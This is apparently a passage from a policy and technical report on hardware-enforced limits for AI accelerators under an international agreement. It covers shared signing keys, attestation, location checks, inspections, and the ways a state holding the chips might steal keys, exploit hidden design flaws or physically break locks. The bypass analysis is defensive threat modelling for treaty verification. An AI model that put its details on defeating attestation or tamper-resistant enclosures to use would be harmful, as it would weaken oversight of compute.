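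Petrie and colleagues go further, suggesting that if authorities approved most of the popular models in advance, the chips that serve ordinary users could routinely run without a licence, and only developers would need one. A rival that refused a licence would then mainly block the development work it feared. Aarne and Petrie add that this fallback could make separate extensions unnecessary, since an expired rule would no longer be a disaster. They doubt that early versions of flexHEG could support it, and they think major states would still reject a system that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

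The fallback also needs its own signing rule, because a leader able to approve its own workloads as safe could bypass every other key.

Another possibility is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. Designers could do this by leaving out the expiry date, so that owners install only the updates they want. If each update still needs the rival's signature, the leader can refuse new demands and the rival can refuse to loosen existing limits. But nobody can force the leader to install a repair if the original firmware turns out to have a security flaw.

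Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet could be useful after a serious AI accident, when governments might ban all large computations and then permit particular kinds one by one. A rival holding a key could ask for something in return for each permission. Broader promises about future rules, such as a commitment that no rule will single out one state, are much harder to express in a form a chip can check.

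Petrie and colleagues also describe a commitment that involves no foreign key. The owner sets its chips to follow certain rules for a fixed period and cannot cancel them, and the chips can prove to outsiders that they are bound this way. If the leader had promised to renew each commitment three months before it ran out, a missed renewal would give the rival three months' notice. The leader would have less to fear from this arrangement because the rival would get no veto. It would also avoid the risk of a fire abroad destroying its stored licences. But the leader would no longer be bound once the period ended.

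### Splitting a key

Designers can make a chip require approval from more than one key holder in several ways. The simplest is to store each holder's public key on the chip and have the chip count valid signatures. Another is to store one public key on the chip and divide the matching private key among the holders.

A straight line shows how the division works. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right. The first holder learns that the height is 10 after one step, the second that it is 13 after two, and the third that it is 16 after three. Any two of them can draw the line and trace it back to 7. A single holder has only one point, and lines through it can start at any height. Real schemes use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that one share gives no clue to the secret. Simmons uses lines and planes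 in a similar way to build more complicated rules.

Once two holders have rebuilt the key, however, the machine they used has all of it and could keep a copy. Threshold signatures avoid this because no machine ever holds the whole key. Some signature schemes use the private key only in multiplication and addition. If the key is the sum of three parts, each holder can do its share of the calculation on its own machine, and the three results add up to one valid signature. The scheme that Petrie chose for the security blocks includes a division by a secret number, so joint signing is possible but takes more work.

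A security block is a small circuit, and checking one joint signature is simpler for it than checking three separate ones. But a joint signature normally does not reveal who took part. Under a 2-of-3 rule, separate signatures would show which parties had signed, so if the custodian had helped the leader, a rival that obtained a copy of the licence would have evidence of it.

How the key is generated matters as much as how the states divide it. If the leader's chip company generated a private key and sent the shares abroad, it could keep the original. To prevent this, the holders would have to generate their shares jointly or each generate its own key.

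Splitting a key among officials without regard to nationality would also be a mistake. If three officials from each state held shares and any three could sign, the leader's three could sign without the rival. Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* treats control under a treaty as a case in which no party can substitute for another. Each state decides how many members of its own team must agree, and the device requires an input from every state. A rival could thus require two of its own officials to approve each use of its key without giving anyone else a say.

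### Keys stolen, destroyed or withheld

A k-of-n rule stays secure if an outsider steals up to k−1 keys, and it still works if accidents destroy up to n−k. These two numbers add up to n−1, so raising k by one lets the rule tolerate one more stolen key but one fewer destroyed key. Tolerating more of both requires more holders.

The most likely thief, though, is the leader, which already has a key. Under 2-of-3, it needs to steal only one more. Under 3-of-3, it needs to steal both of the others, but destroying any one key would permanently stop every chip unless someone had a backup.

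The rival might not notice that its key had been stolen, because signatures made with a copy are indistinguishable from its own. It might find out only when it refused a licence and the chips kept running. A stolen key would also be difficult to replace. If the public key is wired into the silicon, it can't be changed, so the locks on those chips would be useless from then on.

Petrie recommends tamper-resistant signing hardware, joint signatures and different keys for different batches of chips. With ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock a tenth of the chips, provided the rival did not keep all ten keys in the same machine. Petrie also recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places in case keys are destroyed. Each backup could itself be stolen, which is a reason to split it into shares as well as encrypting it.

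In a crisis, the chips would stop receiving new licences whether the rival refused to sign them, a cable was cut or the signing centre was bombed. The leading state would want an emergency override for accidents, but it could also use any override that works without the rival's signature to cheat. Besides licences that last for days, Petrie suggests planning other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or a courier carrying a storage device.

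The leader might also prepare for a refusal by requesting extra licences during calm months and building up a reserve, since each valid licence adds to a security block's allowance. To guard against this, the circuit would need a ceiling on the allowance, or the rival would have to compare the number of licences it signed with the number of chips.

Simmons worked on a military version of the problem of a missing key holder. In his example, each of a missile battery's twelve officers holds a share, but in normal times even all twelve together cannot launch. When tension rises, their commander sends one more piece of information, which lets any two officers launch even if an attack destroys headquarters. Once the alert ends, the codes change and the commander's message no longer works. A rival could likewise give shares to its embassies or to friendly states and activate them at the start of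 a crisis. The leader's chips could then stay licensed even if the rival's capital stopped responding, which would weaken the leader's case for an override.

### Monitoring stations that both sides could trust

Hostile states have faced a similar problem when checking limits on nuclear tests. Small underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), detecting them would take seismic stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart, and therefore inside the United States and the Soviet Union. In the late 1970s Sandia built a station that could run unattended in the country it was monitoring.

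The monitoring state would worry that its host might forge the readings, and the host would worry about what else the station was sending home. Simmons worked on this problem for years at Sandia and set out a solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. The solution chains two or more authentication systems, each contributed by a different party, so that each party has to trust only its own part. None of the data needs to be secret, and the parties could produce an undetectable forgery only if all of them colluded. Outside arbiters could also check the data.

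This is good evidence that enemies can share cryptographic control of a device on one side's territory, but a chip lock requires more. Simmons assumes that the monitoring device itself is sound and that the only way to cheat is to tamper with the data. A host could always wreck the station, but the other side would notice when the data stopped. The station's keys protected information about nuclear tests and did not prevent the tests themselves. A leading state that got around a chip lock could use the chip as well as hide the bypass.

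Signatures can also carry hidden messages. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recounts an American plan from 1978 to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which ones held them. The reports would have carried signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could hide a few bits, and ten are enough to identify one silo in a thousand. By 1998, the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits. A licence for an AI chip is a signature that a foreign state computes and the leader feeds into its own machines, so the leader would want to be sure that nothing on the chip could read a command hidden in the signature.

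### Two keys for one missile

In September 1958 the US Air Force delivered the first of 60 Thor nuclear missiles to Britain. British crews manned them and American personnel maintained the warheads, as Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history AF delivers first Thor IRBM* records. Launching an armed missile required both a British officer's key and an American officer's key, a 2-of-2 rule.

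Law and politics produced this division. Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* explains that Washington initially proposed American crews, which was awkward for the British government at home, and that the McMahon Act, a US law, required the warheads to stay under American control. Twigg and Scott (2000) contrast the Thors, which the two countries controlled jointly, with the similar Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, which came under NATO's supreme commander.

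The American and British governments also needed a way to decide when to turn the keys, so in June 1958 they concluded the Murphy–Dean agreement, which set out how they would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain or British forces with American warheads. Later prime ministers and presidents updated and reaffirmed it, according to *A matter of joint decision*, a history of the agreement. A leading state and a rival would need a similar understanding about what justifies refusing a cryptographic signature.

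The Thor arrangement shows that two states can accept a mutual veto over a weapon of the highest importance. But Britain and the United States were allies, and both had staff at the site. Because the missiles stood on British bases among British crews, Britain was better placed to seize the other key or rewire the switch, though American staff were there to notice. A rival would have no staff in the leader's data centres unless the leader agreed to it. A chip lock also has to work every day for years while the state that wants to open it has the chip, whereas a launch veto has to last only until the crisis passes.

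Owners sometimes get around their own multi-person rules. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, launching the Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom, an American base, required four officers in two separate control centres. According to an account published by the Libertarian Institute, one of the officers later told the scholar Scott Sagan that "we did have a second key" and could have launched alone. This is one person's recollection at second hand, but a rival would fear the situation it describes, in which an operator under pressure has physical access and a spare key.

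### The internet's master key

The closest working example of a multinational k-of-n rule protects the internet's domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the system's answers. The chain of signatures begins with one key for the root zone, the top level of the system. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, keeps that key in tamper-resistant modules at two sites, in California and Virginia.

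About four times a year, staff and volunteers from several countries meet at one of the sites to sign the next few months' working keys. Each site has seven volunteers, and at least three must take part to activate the module. Another seven people hold shares for recovering the key from a backup, and recovery takes five of them. ICANN streams the ceremonies online.

These ceremonies have run since 2010, so shared signing is clearly workable at a few signatures a quarter. The volunteers have less power than it seems, because the smart cards that activate the modules stay in deposit boxes at ICANN's sites and the volunteers carry only the metal keys to the boxes. In February 2020 a safe would not open, and a locksmith drilled into it. Two months later, with the pandemic keeping people at home, several volunteers sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who held the ceremony in their absence and signed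 nine months' worth of material instead of the usual three.

Both were sensible repairs, made in public by an organisation with no motive to cheat. They also show that when one party owns the building where a shared key is kept, that party has final control over the key. The volunteers serve as trusted individuals and do not represent states, and cameras and auditors do much to keep ICANN honest. The root key also does not lock anyone's machine. A network operator who dislikes what it signs can turn off the check or install a different public key. A leading state able to do the same to its own chips would not need to steal or break anything held abroad.

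## How a rival checks that the locks are in place

A rival that holds a signing key has no power over chips that no longer check for its signature. The rival therefore needs regular evidence that the leader's chips still run the agreed firmware and contain the agreed keys. Attestation can supply part of this evidence. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity, firmware or activity, which an outsider can check remotely.

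Attestation is already in commercial use. Companies that rent accelerators in someone else's data centre want to know that the operator has not altered the machines, and Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can produce reports that let them check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a customer checks reports from both the server's main processor and the accelerator. The accelerator releases the keys that protect the customer's session only after these checks succeed.

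### How a chip reports on itself

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, traces the procedure in detail. A rival's version, which would also need a register of the leader's chips, could work like this:

1. At manufacture, the maker fuses a different secret key into each chip. It also signs a certificate, a small file that links the chip to the matching public key.
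2. When the chip starts, it first runs built-in code that nobody can change. This code checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before letting it run.
3. The chip measures its firmware by computing a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. It mixes the fingerprint with its fused secret to produce a second key for signing reports.
4. The rival sends the chip a random number as a challenge.
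5. The chip returns a signed report containing that number and the fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
6. The rival checks the signature and the certificates behind it, looks the chip up in the register, and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved firmware.

The random number prevents the leader from saving a good report and resending it after changing the firmware. But the fingerprints cover only what the chip loaded when it started, so they would stay the same if a flaw let someone alter the firmware while it was running.

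In Nvidia's system, the company supplies the root certificate that anchors the chain, the list of revoked certificates and the list of correct fingerprints. A rival could take over some of this work by keeping its own copy of the register and computing the correct fingerprints from source code that its engineers had read. It would still depend on the maker for the secret key and the unchangeable start-up code.

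Outsiders also find it hard to examine a commercial chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes an attempt to read about 4 million control addresses on an H100 in its protected mode. Nearly all were hidden, but 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia publishes no documentation explaining what those addresses do.

### Keeping old firmware out

A valid signature proves that the key holders once approved a piece of firmware, not that they still do. If version 3 lowers a usage cap, the leader might try to reinstall version 2, which still has valid signatures. Rollback protection prevents this. As Petrie and Aarne explain, the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects any firmware with a lower one. Each important update raises the stored number, which can't be reduced.

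Rollback protection does not help if the leader never installs version 3. The rival would have to notice the old version in the chip's reports, or the old version would have to expire.

Someone with physical access might also disturb the power supply just as the chip checks a signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Petrie and Aarne call this the most common physical attack on firmware protection. In a system like Nvidia's, the attacker would also have to falsify the measurement, or the altered firmware's fingerprint would appear in the next report.

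### One claim from a million chips

The rival cares less about any single chip than about whether a claim such as "no training run has exceeded 10^26 operations" is true. It cannot take a developer's word for this. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a developer could say it uses 80% of its computing power to serve users and 20% to train models, when the whole data centre is working on one training run.

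FlexHEG's guarantee processors could provide better evidence, because each keeps a log of all the computation that may have contributed to the data on its chip. A processor could compare the logged total with the cap and sign only the result, rather than the full log, which would reveal how many chips worked together and how much each one did.

A collecting machine could then send a challenge to every chip in the register, check the answers and sign a single statement that all 1,000,000 chips had replied and none had exceeded the cap. The rival would learn nothing about the models, the data or which chips had worked together. Every chip has to answer to prevent what O'Gara and colleagues call selective reporting, in which the leader leaves out chips that took part in a forbidden run.

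Both states would also have to trust the collecting machine. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where such calculations can run without exposing secrets. They also propose simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort.

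Claims about what kind of work the chips did are harder to support than claims about how much they did. Software could look for signs of training in a chip's power use, memory use and communication, but a developer could try different disguises for a forbidden run until the software failed to detect it. Keeping the software secret would not work well against a state, and a rival would want to inspect it anyway. Petrie and Aarne suggest re-examining old logs whenever the software improves, which might reveal cheating that earlier versions missed.

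### What the reports leave out

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) divides the verification of a chip agreement into two tasks. Inspectors must establish that few advanced chips are in use at undeclared sites, and that few of the chips at declared sites lack the required features. Attestation mainly helps with the declared sites. A chip missing from the register never receives a challenge, and one that does not respond provides no evidence of what it is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, they monitor only the computing power that owners choose to show.

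Even a correct answer may not come from the right chip. If the maker kept a copy of a chip's secret key, it could use the copy to make an ordinary computer imitate the chip. That computer would answer every challenge with the approved fingerprints, while the real chip ran other firmware or was in another building.

Some designs derive the key from tiny physical irregularities in the chip or its enclosure instead of storing it. This makes the key hard to read with a scanner, and Petrie and Aarne note that tampering with such an enclosure would destroy the key. But a dishonest maker could design a hidden way to read the key before the chip left the factory, so the rival would also need some oversight of production.

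### When chips go missing

Suppose the register lists 1,000,000 chips and only 950,000 respond. The leader says the other 50,000 are broken, in storage or in transit between sites, which will be true of some. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a million chips would have 4,500 failures a year, far fewer than 50,000. But the rate is based on only about five replacements a year, so the true rate could be quite different.

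Even without exceeding the normal failure rate, a cheat could collect 22,500 chips in five years by falsely reporting them as broken. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that a large group of chips that suddenly stopped reporting would arouse suspicion. The rival could then refuse to license the missing chips. It would not have to find them first, because they would stop working when their last licences ran out. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar requirement to disable chips that are not at their registered locations.

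The rival would need to know which chip each licence was for. In Petrie's firmware design, the licence contains the chip's identity number. The random numbers from his security blocks do not by themselves identify a chip, so the leader could pass off a hidden chip's requests as those of a declared one. The declared chip would then have no licence, so the leader would gain secrecy but no extra computing power, unless the rival had been signing more licences than the declared chips needed. Each chip could sign its licence requests with its attestation key to prevent this substitution.

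Refusing licences works only on chips whose locks are intact. If the leader took the 50,000 chips away and broke their locks, it could run them without licences. The rule could also stop chips that were still in place, since a cut cable can make a whole data centre look missing. The states could allow a grace period and let inspectors visit sites that had lost their connection.

### Census, inspections and cameras

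The register would have to start with a census of existing chips. Aarne and Petrie expect chipmakers' records to cover most of them, because fairly few multinational companies own the great majority and already keep records for export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates chip registers as near-term and analyzing trade data as deployable now. But governments can press companies to falsify records, and these records would come from the leader's own companies. Researchers also cannot trace some chips to an owner, possibly around a million worldwide, and the census might miss some of these.

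The census would include chips without locks. The leader could send some back to a workshop to have locks fitted and take others out of use. Scher and Thiergart note that a state can easily show that chips are not running, for example by stacking them on a table, because they need racks, cooling and network equipment to work.

After the census, inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips to confirm that they were there and look for signs of tampering. The number of visits needed depends on how many chips the leader has altered. The figures below assume that an inspector recognises every altered chip.

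| Altered chips among 1,000,000 | Random inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 30 |
| 10,000 | About 300 |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 100 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Random inspections are therefore good at exposing the large-scale tampering that a forbidden training run would require. They are nearly useless against the theft of a finished model because, according to Aarne and Petrie, a single compromised device may be enough to steal it.

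Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server company, over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen, then confirm a chip's identity by switching it on and requesting attestation. The inspectors would have to disconnect the machine from the network first, or a replica could forward the request to the real chip elsewhere.

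To cover the time between visits, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each device log whenever it is switched on or off. The owner would have to explain any gaps, which would make it harder to take a chip away for tampering and return it unnoticed. They also suggest tamper-resistant cameras, placed so that they don't reveal what the chips are computing.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate a convincing live video of a data centre. Their safeguards include cameras with built-in cryptographic identities, each in view of at least one other camera. Nuclear inspectors combine cameras with laser scanners that detect movement around guarded items, so a cheat would have to deceive several systems at once.

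The rival could also request particular chips at short notice. For exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or similar office. A leader would probably not want to send its best accelerators to its rival, which could take them apart, but it might agree to send them to a neutral laboratory.

None of these checks at declared sites would find a secret site. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's clandestine nuclear-weapons programme. It later began to use a much broader range of information about each state.

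### Finding a chip by signal delay

Ordinary attestation does not show where a chip is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes. To check location, a landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. If the signal travels through glass fibre, which is slower, the limit is about 1,000 kilometres. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area further.

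Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, so the checker may estimate distance from typical speeds instead of the physical limit. This gives a tighter estimate but makes cheating possible. If a 10-millisecond reply normally comes from 500 kilometres away, a chip 1,000 kilometres away with a direct private line will seem to be only 500 kilometres away. A cheat can also slow the replies down, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that the checker can assume the worst about any chip it cannot place.

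The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, on which much of the later work builds, found the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. It judged the precision good enough for export controls, where the main question is often which country a chip is in. A rival, though, would want to know whether a chip was in the declared building or in a secret one 20 kilometres away. That distance adds only about 0.2 milliseconds to the reply time, which small variations in network traffic or signing time could hide, so the rival would need a landmark in or beside each data centre. O'Gara and colleagues list as open questions how accurate the method can be in different regions and how to check data centres that have no outside connection.

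Two assessments from September 2026 consider whether the method is ready for exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high and think it could be in place in about a year. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. A rudimentary version has worked on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own for release on its newer Blackwell chips. The check cannot track chips in transit or storage, because a chip must be installed and connected to reply.

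CSET is more cautious. It compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found signal-delay checks backed by physical inspections the most robust and feasible. It expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and recommends a testing period before regulators mandate any one approach. It thinks the checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

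Both assessments concern chips sold abroad, where the suspect is a buyer or smuggler and the chipmaker wants the check to work. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, the chipmaker writes the firmware, provides the secret keys and sets up the landmark servers. If a leading state locked its own chips, the companies doing these three jobs would be under the authority of the state the rival was trying to check.

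CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A rival could instead run its own near the leader's data centres, much as each superpower would have relied on seismic stations inside the other's territory. But the leader's network companies would still carry the signals, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that timing is easier to manipulate with an internet provider's help.

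More landmarks would not solve the problem of a copied key. A small computer in the declared building could hold the copy and answer every challenge on time, while the real chip worked somewhere else. To rule out a copy, the rival would have to watch how the key got into the chip.

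## Whether the maker of the chips can be bound by them

Engineers usually design locks to keep out people who did not build them. Petrie, for example, designed the embedded off-switch mainly to stop a secret billion-dollar project outside any government from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Petrie treats an open attack by a state that holds the chips as the "ambitious" case, and adds that such a state may have helped to design and manufacture them. A leader that locks its own accelerators fits this description, so its rival faces the hardest case from the start.

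In their analysis of flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert from overt adversaries. A covert state wants others to believe it is keeping the agreement, so it can only do what inspectors and spies will miss. It might still employ hundreds of specialists. (Dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests.) An overt state has decided to break the agreement openly and might employ thousands.

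### Weaknesses hidden in the design

Merely knowing the design helps the leader least where the lock relies on signatures. A good signature scheme stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, so the leader's engineers could not forge a licence even if they knew every detail of a security block.

Physical defences depend more on secrecy than cryptography does. Petrie and Aarne note that makers of secure enclosures publish little about them, because attackers have a bigger advantage in hardware than in cryptography. The company that designed an enclosure knows where the sensors are and what they fail to detect. Engineers who know an accelerator's layout might also find a route through the chip that no security block controls, or deliberately leave one. Petrie proposes that auditors check the layout to confirm that several security blocks control each route.

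A deliberate flaw is more dangerous than inside knowledge, because it can look like an honest design choice. Aarne and Petrie point to two American encryption standards that people have suspected the National Security Agency (NSA) of weakening. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, generated random numbers using constants that the standard did not properly explain. Cryptographers showed in 2007 that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that made the output predictable. The NSA also made unexplained changes to the other, the DES cipher of the 1970s, but researchers eventually learned that these changes had strengthened it against a form of attack that was not yet public, although its key was too short. An honest leader could face the same suspicion for years with no good way to dispel it.

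Random numbers matter to the off-switch too, since each block sends one out with its licence request. If the leader could predict the numbers its chips would produce next year, it could submit them now among genuine requests and stockpile licences. The rival might notice that it was signing too many. A generator that repeated old numbers on a hidden signal would be worse, because old licences would work again. Petrie acknowledges that random number generators are hard to verify and suggests that some blocks use a counter instead. With daily licences, a counter would need about 2,000 one-time fuses per block to last five years. However, the voltage that writes the fuses would come from outside the block, where someone might be able to disable it.

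Physical parts offer more places to hide a flaw. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that helps design an enclosure and makes it vulnerable to a particular kind of laser. They think it may be very difficult to rule out such weaknesses with confidence.

### Copied secrets and compelled companies

Whoever loads a secret into a chip can keep a copy. Copied attestation keys, for example, could fool a rival's checks. The main type of security block avoids this problem because it stores only a public key, which cannot be used to forge licences.

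Some of Petrie's backup blocks store secrets, and if the leader's factory writes those secrets, the leader knows them. The rival would have to load the secrets itself or accept such blocks only if they are a small minority of the total.

A similar problem affects enclosures that protect an accelerator by encrypting its firmware with a key that tampering destroys. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker who obtained the firmware once could revive all its chips, and that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. A leader could ask the manufacturer for it.

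The state could also use the law to compel the chip company. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign firmware that would weaken the passcode lock on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case the following month after another party unlocked the phone. The order could have worked because the phone needed only Apple's signature to accept new firmware. If a chip also required a rival state's signature on each firmware update, an order to the chip company would not be enough.

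Such an order could still cover anything the company does before the chip is finished. A government could tell the company to add a second public key to the circuit, copy secrets during manufacture or give the rival false production records, and to keep the order secret. Apple could resist publicly partly because the order it received was public. Manufacturing abroad might limit this power somewhat. Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States, but TSMC, based in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a secret American scheme might need a foreign company's help.

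### What a wired-in key does bind

Suppose the leader has a million finished chips with the rival's public key wired into their circuits and no hidden flaws. The leader cannot calculate the private key, and its chip company has never held it. A firmware update cannot replace the public key. To keep the chips running without the rival's consent, the leader must steal the private key, find a mistake in the locks or physically alter the chips. This constraint binds even a government with complete legal control of the manufacturer.

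Petrie prefers to wire the key into the circuit rather than write it into fuses after manufacture, when someone could set it wrongly by accident or on purpose. But a wired-in key constrains only chips that already exist, because the key is part of the pattern on the masks and the leader can order different masks for its next batch.

A dishonest batch of chips could contain both the rival's key and one belonging to the leader, yet behave like an honest batch in ordinary use. A chip would stop when the rival withheld a licence and start again when the rival sent a valid one, but neither test would reveal that the chip also accepted licences from the leader. To find the second key, the rival would have to examine the silicon or watch the manufacturer make the chip.

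### Opening finished chips

A leading state that no longer cares about being watched can spend as long as it likes in its laboratories trying to break the locks on its own chips. Its rival then needs to know how much work each chip takes, because the leader would have to break thousands of them to escape a cap on training.

The off-switch is designed to make that a huge amount of work. A focused ion beam machine can cut and redraw tiny circuits, but Petrie notes that the smallest features of current AI chips are too fine for most common versions to resolve. With 10,000 blocks on a chip, disabling most of them would take more than 5,000 edits. If each edit took one minute and never failed, a single chip would take about 83 hours. A thousand machines running day and night would unlock about 290 chips a day and need almost a year to unlock 100,000.

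A sealed enclosure has one barrier per device instead of thousands. Suppose a crew can open one enclosure a day but destroys half of the chips. A thousand crews would free 500 chips a day, or 100,000 in 200 days. If each crew could open ten a day, they would need 20 days. The self-destruct mechanism would slow the leader down, but a state with a million chips can tolerate losing many of them, including those its crews ruin while learning.

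These rates are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones. Petrie and Aarne believe states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate. When they wrote in 2025, nobody had publicly broken any of the four products on sale with the highest US government rating for tamper resistance, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. The four products protect small security processors, not accelerators that give off as much heat as a room heater. O'Gara and colleagues, several of whom are hardware-security researchers, list resistance to physical attack by states among the problems that still need research.

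### How commercial locks have fared

In 2021 Nvidia tried to make its gaming cards less attractive to people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The limiter on its RTX 3060 card halved the mining rate through changes to the hardware, the start-up firmware and the driver (the software that connects the card to a computer), according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Nvidia then published a test driver that removed the limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* reports that the company admitted the mistake, despite earlier claims that several layers of security made the limiter unhackable. The test driver had included code meant for internal development. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating.

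Nvidia extended its hash-rate limits to more cards in May 2021. A year later, the mining-software company NiceHash announced that it could fully unlock some of them, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported. Later that month, NiceHash considered every card in the series either fully or 90% unlocked, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

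Nvidia also sold a card for miners, the CMP 170HX, which contained a restricted version of its A100 data-centre accelerator. In a September 2026 conference talk, Krohn reported restoring the card's full computing speed and 64 gigabytes of memory (*FACEB13D exploit*, 2026).

Nvidia wanted these limits to hold, and non-state actors still defeated them. A government that wanted its own company's locks to fail would have an easier task. But the limiter was a much weaker lock than the off-switch or flexHEG, and it did not need a foreign signature. The driver mistake is the most relevant part, because engineers need unrestricted versions of a product to test it. If the leader's chip company kept unlocked test chips or firmware that could bypass the locks, the leader could use them to defect, and they would look like ordinary engineering equipment. The rival would want those test versions to need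 its signature too.

Secure processors have a more troubling record. Cloud companies use protected areas in Intel and AMD server processors to hide customers' data from the machine's operator. KU Leuven, a Belgian university involved in the work, announced that researchers had extracted protected information from such processors in 2025 with a device that cost less than 50 euros. Another attack that year, TEE.fail, used equipment costing under $1,000. SecurityWeek reported that the attack could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys that an attacker could use to run AI work outside the protections of Nvidia's confidential computing. The machine could still pass Nvidia's attestation check.

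Both attacks required physical access, and SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD did not seem concerned about the cheaper one for that reason. A leading state always has physical access to its own data centres, so their lack of concern makes sense only when the attacker would have to break into someone else's.

Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors. With that secret, an attacker could sign reports for firmware that a processor was not running. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) covered research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A customer could check a genuine machine and then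 unknowingly send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

A rival therefore shouldn't rely on today's commercial attestation as its only evidence about a hostile state's chips. The attacks are weaker evidence against purpose-built locks, because they defeated reports and protected memory, and extracting an attestation key would not give the leader a valid operating licence. Petrie and Aarne also note that Nvidia did not claim its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Still, the equipment cost little, so a rival shouldn't assume a lock is strong because breaking it sounds difficult.

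### Designs that both sides can accept

Existing commercial designs would be the quickest to adopt, but Aarne and Petrie expect them to be inadequate. Chipmakers rush new products to market, and buyers can't easily judge their security. Open designs allow much more scrutiny. OpenTitan and Caliptra, for example, are open-source designs for the part of a chip that checks firmware and holds keys. Harack and colleagues suggest offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw, which could attract more testing than the two states could organise themselves.

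Publishing a design does not prove that nobody has hidden a flaw in it, though. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that engineers from both sides justify every design choice to each other. Unexplained constants like those in Dual_EC would be an obvious reason to object. If suspicion remained, the states could design the parts together from scratch. Aarne and Petrie think this would be especially useful for the enclosure, since engineers can verify a processor's logic more rigorously than a physical barrier. American and Soviet technical teams cooperated in a similar way on nuclear verification during the Cold War.

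States that cannot agree on a common design could each supply a processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden flaw in the leader's processor would be of little use, because the rival's processor would not reproduce it. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. A third country could also trust the device as long as it believed the two blocs would not collude.

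Under this arrangement, the rival could stop the leader's chips by making its own processor disagree, without refusing a licence or using any key. Petrie and Aarne describe a three-processor version that needs only two matching results to continue. That would prevent one processor from stopping the machine, but it would bring back the need for a neutral party, because a third supplier that sided with the leader could help it outvote the rival's processor.

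The circuit that compares the outputs also needs protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, with a different bloc building each. They also consider having each bloc design the enclosures for the other's chips. The rival would have a strong incentive to make the enclosures around the leader's accelerators secure, and the leader's engineers would not know their weaknesses in advance. To ease the leader's fear of a backdoor, the rival would have no access to the enclosures once they were in use. But the leader would still have its most valuable computers inside foreign-built enclosures that might be able to destroy them.

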